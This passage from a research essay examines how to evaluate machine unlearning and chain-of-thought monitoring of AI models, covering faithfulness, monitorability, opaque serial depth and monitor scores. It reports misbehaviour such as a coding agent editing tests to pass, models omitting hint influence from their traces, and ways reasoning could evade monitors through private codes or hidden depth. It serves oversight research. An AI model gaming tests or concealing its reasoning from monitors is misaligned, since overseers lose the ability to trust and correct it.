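Recovery alone shows little here, because seven of the ten networks retrained without the class recovered it too. Speed is more informative, since all three SSD networks recovered the class within 35 epochs and none of the retrained networks did. If SSD networks were equivalent to retrained ones, the rule of succession would give three such early recoveries a probability of 1/12 × 2/13 × 3/14, or 1 in 364. If SSD's rate of early recovery could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the probability would be 1 in 4. The likelihood ratio is therefore 91 to 1 against equivalence. This somewhat overstates the case, because the 35-epoch limit was taken from these results, but the SSD networks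 also kept far more of their accuracy on the other classes.

The forgotten class recovered fastest after SCRUB, but the networks then misclassified every image from the other classes. A network that assigned all images to the forgotten class would get the same score, so this recovery is weak evidence of what SCRUB left behind. After Amnesiac, representations of the forgotten class were among the least like those of retrained networks, yet the class did not recover within the limits of the test. Amnesiac therefore fails the strict definition of removal, but it might satisfy someone who only wanted the network to lose the class.

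Some methods look better under a different recovery test. Gao and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new last layer on all the data, including the forgotten classes. The table shows the new layer's accuracy on those classes. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are similar collections with more classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
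|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

The second row is needed to interpret the table, because features that a network learns from other classes often work well for a class it has never seen. Without that row, every unlearning method would seem to have failed. When one CIFAR-100 class was forgotten, the retrained network even scored higher than the original, so the unlearned networks' high scores in that column are not evidence of leftover knowledge. But in the last column, all three methods scored at least 24 points above the retrained network, which is hard to explain unless much of the old knowledge remained.

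Gao and colleagues nevertheless treat lower accuracy as better, even when it falls below that of the retrained network. They modified several methods to tie the last layer to the features, and one modified method reduced the new layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%. This would be an error if the goal were to delete a person's records, because the network now differs from one that never had them. It might be an improvement when removing a dangerous capability, since a model that never learned the capability but could easily learn it is still a risk.

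### Learning new features in order to forget

*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) shows that matching a retrained model can require a network to learn something new. In the paper's dataset, a simple shortcut always predicts the correct label. A second feature also predicts the label in most of the data, but in a small group of examples the relationship is reversed and strong enough to cancel the effect overall. A network trained on all the data learns the shortcut and ignores the second feature. A network retrained without the small group relies mainly on the second feature. This holds however small the group is.

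In this example, when the group is small, unlearning by assigning it random labels leaves the model dependent on the shortcut. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance of features, but it can take nearly as long as retraining from scratch. So a rationale that describes unlearning purely as erasure can be false even when the method erases everything it was supposed to.

Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight methods for deleting 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from an image classifier, with 20 runs per method. They gave each network a new last layer, trained on the retain set and half of the forget set. Methods whose features differed more from those of retrained networks also tended to differ more in accuracy on the forget set, some scoring higher than the retrained networks and some lower. The unlearned networks also often lacked features that retraining would have kept.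 On a separate flower-classification task, retrained networks were 90.3% accurate, compared with 75.5% for networks unlearned with random labels.

Dolgova and colleagues restored some of the missing features and removed some of the surplus ones to check that the features were responsible. The networks then behaved more like retrained networks, and adding random features did not have the same effect. The results also show why a single score for forgetting can mislead. A deviation in either direction shows that unlearning was not equivalent to retraining, but only surplus knowledge suggests that a dangerous capability remains.

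All the studies with retrained networks used small image classifiers, where retraining takes little compute and every image has a class label. Retraining a large language model for comparison often takes too much compute. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, as long as researchers say what the substitute leaves out.

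### Filtering data before training

A developer can also try to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is nothing to suppress. Evidence that an unlearned model still contains its old knowledge does not count against this rationale, because filtering doesn't depend on removing knowledge the model has already learned.

Filtering can also fail because the filter misses relevant documents, or because the model works out the knowledge from what remains, as the network in Triantafillou and colleagues' example still recognizes circles. In the image experiments, class labels made the filter essentially perfect, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to list every training example of a behaviour, and some abilities arise from so many kinds of data that there may be no natural set to leave out.

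The retrained networks in the image experiments are in effect filtered models, so they show how much protection a perfect filter gives. They scored zero on the missing class, but seven of Yong and colleagues' ten networks could learn it from five images, though their other abilities became considerably worse. Filtering can therefore keep a model from acquiring knowledge during training without preventing someone from teaching it that knowledge later. A developer who needs to prevent later teaching has to claim that the model resists learning, which is a different rationale and requires different tests.

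### When suppression is enough

Removal fits the sound-mechanism model well. A hit rate would summarize the evidence for it poorly, because testers could add ordinary questions until one successful recovery barely lowered the rate. With 999 clean answers and one controlled recovery, the method passes 99.9% of tests, but the knowledge is probably still in the model.

The fit is imperfect because the approximate definition allows degrees of removal. A model that relearns a topic only slightly faster than a retrained one may be close enough for practical purposes. The test of soundness also depends on how often and how quickly retrained models learn the same thing, and ten retrained networks give only a rough estimate of that.

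The hit-rate model fits a claim that knowledge is suppressed under stated conditions. Suppose a company claims that users who can only send text prompts will obtain the forbidden knowledge in fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000. One leak doesn't refute this, and about 3,000 independent attempts without a leak would support it at 95% confidence, provided that the attempts resemble what users will try. That resemblance is hard to achieve if some users are looking for weaknesses, because they will concentrate on whatever prompts work. To cover those users, the company again needs a rationale, in this case a reason to think that no such prompts exist or that nobody will find them.

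Some developers would object that they never needed to remove the information. If the risk is that users will extract private data or unsafe instructions, it may be enough that the model does not give them out. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the goal is only to control outputs. A retrained model might not be what the developer wants, since it could still answer from other sources in its training data or make up an answer because it lacks the real one. A model that retains instructions for making a weapon but reliably refuses to give them could be safer than a retrained model that has inferred them from the remaining data and does not refuse.

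This objection succeeds as long as the conditions hold. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can limit users to prompts, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further. The company could also accidentally undo the suppression in a routine update, because training on unrelated data can bring suppressed knowledge back. The old hit rate would then not apply to the updated model.

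## Which model fits chain-of-thought evidence

A reasoning model's chain of thought, or trace, is in words, unlike its activations, so a person or another model can search it for misbehaviour that the final answer would not reveal.

Suppose a coding agent cannot fix a program, so it edits the program's tests to make them pass. Its trace includes the sentence "Changing the expected value will be quicker." Someone who wants to rely on such traces could make three different claims:

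- The trace is faithful. The consideration it states really helped to produce the edit.
- The behaviour is monitorable. A monitor that reads the trace detects edited tests more accurately than a simple baseline does.
- The trace is necessary. The agent could not have worked out the edit without writing down some of the reasoning.

Monitorability is a hit rate, whereas faithfulness and necessity are reasons to expect a monitor to succeed. Each claim can be true without the others. The agent might have decided on the edit before it wrote anything, which would make the sentence unfaithful, but a monitor reading it would still catch the edit. A faithful trace might describe the edit in technical terms that the monitor can't interpret, and necessary reasoning might take a form that no monitor can read.

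### A monitor that failed and one that succeeded

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports this separation with two studies. In the security study, DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues fed its written analyses back into the model and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probes had to detect whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data, or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes' AUC (the same measure as AUROC) ranged from 0.84 to 0.98.

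But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the activations may reflect only the words the model had read. In 170 of the 200 cases, the text was the explanation that followed the reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Li and colleagues then neutralized the direction in the activations that one probe used to detect an identified vulnerability. The model's verdict on the code changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. This is some evidence that the direction influences the verdict, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.051).

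A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury agreed with a human reviewer on 25 of 59 analyses (42%), while calling every analysis correct would have matched the reviewer on 31 (53%). In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that an overflow could occur because a hidden end-of-text character could make one function underestimate the memory that two others would need. All three functions stop at the same character, so the overflow could not happen that way. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

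The jury had all the information it needed, so its failure is not evidence that the traces were unfaithful. It probably did not understand the code well enough. The study does not show that the traces were faithful either, because the evidence from the activations is too weak. The 0.42 figure also does not estimate how the jury would do in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues deliberately oversampled cases that the monitor got wrong. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 0.66 against a baseline of 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. A jury of models from three companies scored 0.71 in an exploratory test.

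The authority-hint study had the opposite outcome. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions and added a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. On a question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, for example, the model correctly chose pilgrimage without the hint but switched to trade routes with it. A monitor received the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer for 22 selected cases. The hint had changed the answer in 11 of them and had not in the other 11, and the monitor classified all 22 correctly.

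But every changed answer was the professor's option and every unchanged one was correct, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The result supports using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but provides no evidence that reading the trace helped. To measure how much the trace helps, researchers would have to run the monitor with and without the trace on cases where the answer alone does not show whether it was swayed.

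Li and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that carried the professor's influence. In seven analyses, they copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the correct answer. A search across many locations found one where copying seemed to move the preference back more in the swayed cases than in the others, but further tests did not confirm the difference. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too limited to find it, so the failed search does not rule out a mechanism or show that the traces are unfaithful. The professor was mentioned in 73% of the selected traces, but a trace can mention an influence and still misdescribe its effect.

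Li and colleagues propose that researchers list the links between a model's computation, its trace, its answer and the monitor's verdict, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is "licensed" only if evidence supports every link it depends on. By this standard, a university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers on questions like these, but could not present the traces to students as accounts of how the model reached its answers.

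### One unfaithful trace when faithfulness is a rate

Hints are also the most common way to measure faithfulness. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a user's stated opinion, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young counted a trace as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

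One well-established omission refutes a developer's claim that a model always acknowledges a hint that changes its answer, but not a claim that it does so 89.9% of the time, which implies about one omission in ten. Suppose an observer knows that a model has either the highest acknowledgement rate in Young's study (89.9%) or the lowest (39.7%), but not which. An omission is about six times as probable at the lowest rate (60.3% against 10.1%), so it is moderately strong evidence for that rate. Each acknowledgement is about 2.3 times as probable at the highest rate, so three of them would more than cancel the omission.

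A particular trace is still either faithful or not, and an unfaithful one can matter a great deal if its cause also affects the cases a monitor is meant to catch. An average rate does not show whether it does. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. On an even mixture, its rate would be about 48%, which is far from the rate for either kind. In Young's own results, models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to sycophancy and only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

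The rate also depends on the scorer. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A single apparent omission may therefore reflect the scorer's idea of what counts as an acknowledgement. Before treating it as a well-understood failure, an observer has to check that the hint caused the change and that the trace actually omitted the hint.

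A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the influence but deliberately avoid mentioning it to the user. They may instead leave it out simply because answers are shorter. In either case, a monitor that sees only the answer misses information in the trace.

### Whether faithfulness measures agree

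Researchers can avoid judging acknowledgements by testing whether an answer depends on the trace. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left hint tests out of their comparison because the results are sensitive to how researchers identify an acknowledgement. They instead used four measures that alter the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols or paraphrasing it. If the answer depends on what the trace says, the first three changes should make the original answer less likely, and paraphrasing should not change its likelihood.

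A fifth measure compares the words of the question that influenced the trace with those that influenced the answer. Sun and colleagues call all five measures "contextual". Their "parametric" measure uses unlearning to suppress the knowledge behind a step in the trace, then checks whether the answer changes. As with unlearning in general, suppressing one piece of knowledge may damage others.

Sun and colleagues trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to score higher on one measure at a time and checked whether their other scores improved. Among the four trace-altering measures, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second set. Training on the inserted-mistakes measure worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 comparisons. Training on the parametric measure improved contextual scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons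 on the first set and 23 of 25 on the second.

The mixed results suggest that the measures track related but different properties, because training that increased a single shared property should have raised all of them. But training can also raise a score without making a trace more faithful. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no measure can serve as a standard for the others, because nobody has independent access to the model's true reasoning.

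Faithfulness is hard to treat as a hypothesis that is simply true or false, because "the trace is faithful" could mean that the answer depends on the trace's content, that the trace mentions every important influence, or that each step corresponds to knowledge the model used. An experiment can refute one of these claims for a given trace without refuting the others. The sound-mechanism model applies once someone states which dependence they are claiming.

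### The argument from necessity

The necessity argument starts from the structure of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers. It can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. So if a task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, some intermediate results must appear in the trace.

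Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measurement. They represent a network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. Adding eight numbers takes three steps because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. That circuit is usually impossible to find, so they calculate upper bounds on the depth.

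For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound for a text of T tokens is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T.

At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps, so a long input gives the model very little extra room for hidden sequential reasoning.

Other designs would allow much longer opaque paths. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so an opaque path can run along the text as well as up through the layers. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, such a path could have 10,100 stages instead of 100. A model that fed its final hidden state back in place of a written token would allow still longer paths, and one with an unreadable permanent memory would put no limit on their length.

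The argument therefore has three premises that evidence could refute:

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Results can return from late layers to early ones only through written tokens | A design that feeds hidden states back |
| The task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows | The model completes the task without a trace |
| The tokens keep roughly their ordinary meanings | The model uses familiar words as a private code |

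The premise about tasks is the hardest to establish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems that a longer sequential computation can solve efficiently. But these results describe what happens as problems grow, not whether a specific act of sabotage would fit within 11,662 steps. A task can also be hard for people without needing many steps in sequence.

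*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for deciding which tokens count as interpretable. The model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material that people can understand. Developers must not have added symbols or hidden vectors to its possible outputs, or made it treat the tokens as some other kind of data. A developer can apply these rules before training begins.

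However, ordinary later training does not change the depth score, even if it makes the traces illegible. A low score supports the claim that long reasoning must pass through tokens, but not the claim that a monitor will understand those tokens, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

### What models can do without a trace

Tests with the trace switched off show which tasks a model can do without one. Researchers summarize the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon without a trace had doubled about once a year. Their median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

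OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The figures are rough, partly because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the paper's 37 benchmarks, so those tests were too easy to measure its limit. Still, even the low end of the wider range exceeds the forecast for 2028.

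A change of design may not be the explanation. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers more than once, but the experts it spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

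If that statement is right, depth was probably not what held earlier models back. A model of similar depth can now do tasks they failed at, still without a trace, so they must have been using the available steps less effectively. A model's failure without a trace is therefore weak evidence that the task requires one, because a later model with the same structural limit may succeed. Astra has reduced the range of tasks to which developers can safely apply the argument that sufficiently long sequential reasoning must pass through tokens, though it does not refute that argument.

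### A monitor's record on the next model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. A second model, the monitor, answered questions about Astra's behavior, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI gave the monitor only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything.

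The score multiplies two hit rates: the proportion of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the proportion of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flagged everything would therefore score zero. When the monitor was given only traces, its average score was lower for Astra than for Sol at most trace lengths. It was also generally lower when the monitor was given everything. With actions alone, the average was higher for Astra, though some of that advantage reflects quirks of the tests. In one environment, most of the difference came from two cases in which the monitor missed the behaviour in Sol.

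Most of the decline in the trace-only scores came from Astra's shorter traces, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes empty. In several environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. It persisted in others, including a set of health questions where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers but the traces gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion.

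A monitor's past hit rate can mislead when the model changes. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations when the trace is long and 40% when it is short or empty. If the old model writes a long trace in 90% of violations, the monitor catches 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 85%, of them. If the new model writes a long trace in only half of violations, the same monitor catches 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%.

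A developer who had recorded results by trace length could have predicted the 65% by measuring the length of the new model's traces. But that forecast relies on the rationale that length determines how much the monitor can detect, and on the health questions, matching for length did not restore the old performance.

OpenAI adds that Astra seems better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. A monitor assigned these flags, so the counts alone can't show whether Astra behaved better or the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to have caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which are visible without the reasoning trace, and action-only monitoring worked better on Astra.

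### Monitoring without faithfulness

Some researchers hold that a monitor doesn't need faithful traces. Li and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that monitorability is what matters for monitoring a model in use, and Young cites a similar argument by Baker and colleagues that unfaithful traces can still be highly informative. Others treat the faithful flow of information through the trace as a requirement for monitoring.

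The first view is right about what a hit rate requires. If the coding agent writes "Changing the expected value will be quicker" whenever it edits a test, a monitor can use that sentence to detect the edit, even if the agent always writes it after deciding. One missed edit would slightly lower the monitor's measured hit rate without refuting anything. For a given model, behaviour and monitor, tests against known answers are also better evidence of monitorability than any measure of faithfulness, as the jury's failure on the security analyses suggests.

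The difficulty comes when developers want to rely on the monitor beyond the tested conditions. If the sentence is an afterthought, further training could remove it without affecting the agent's ability to edit tests. But if the agent needs the sentence to work out the edit, training that removed it would also remove the ability, unless the agent learned another way to do the task. So developers have a reason to expect the monitor to keep working if the trace has to contain the information that the monitor uses, even if the trace is not fully faithful.

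Monitorability fits the hit-rate model as long as the AI model and the kind of case stay the same. Necessity fits the sound-mechanism model better than faithfulness does, because its premises are specific and a single success without a trace can refute the claim that the AI model needs one for that task. Faithfulness fits the sound-mechanism model when the claim is about a dependence stated in a particular trace, but a claim about all of an AI model's traces is usually about a rate.

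OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, which supports relying on its traces for tasks it cannot do without them. Developers can look for those tasks by switching the trace off and trying hard to get the model to succeed anyway. They would have to repeat the test for each new model.
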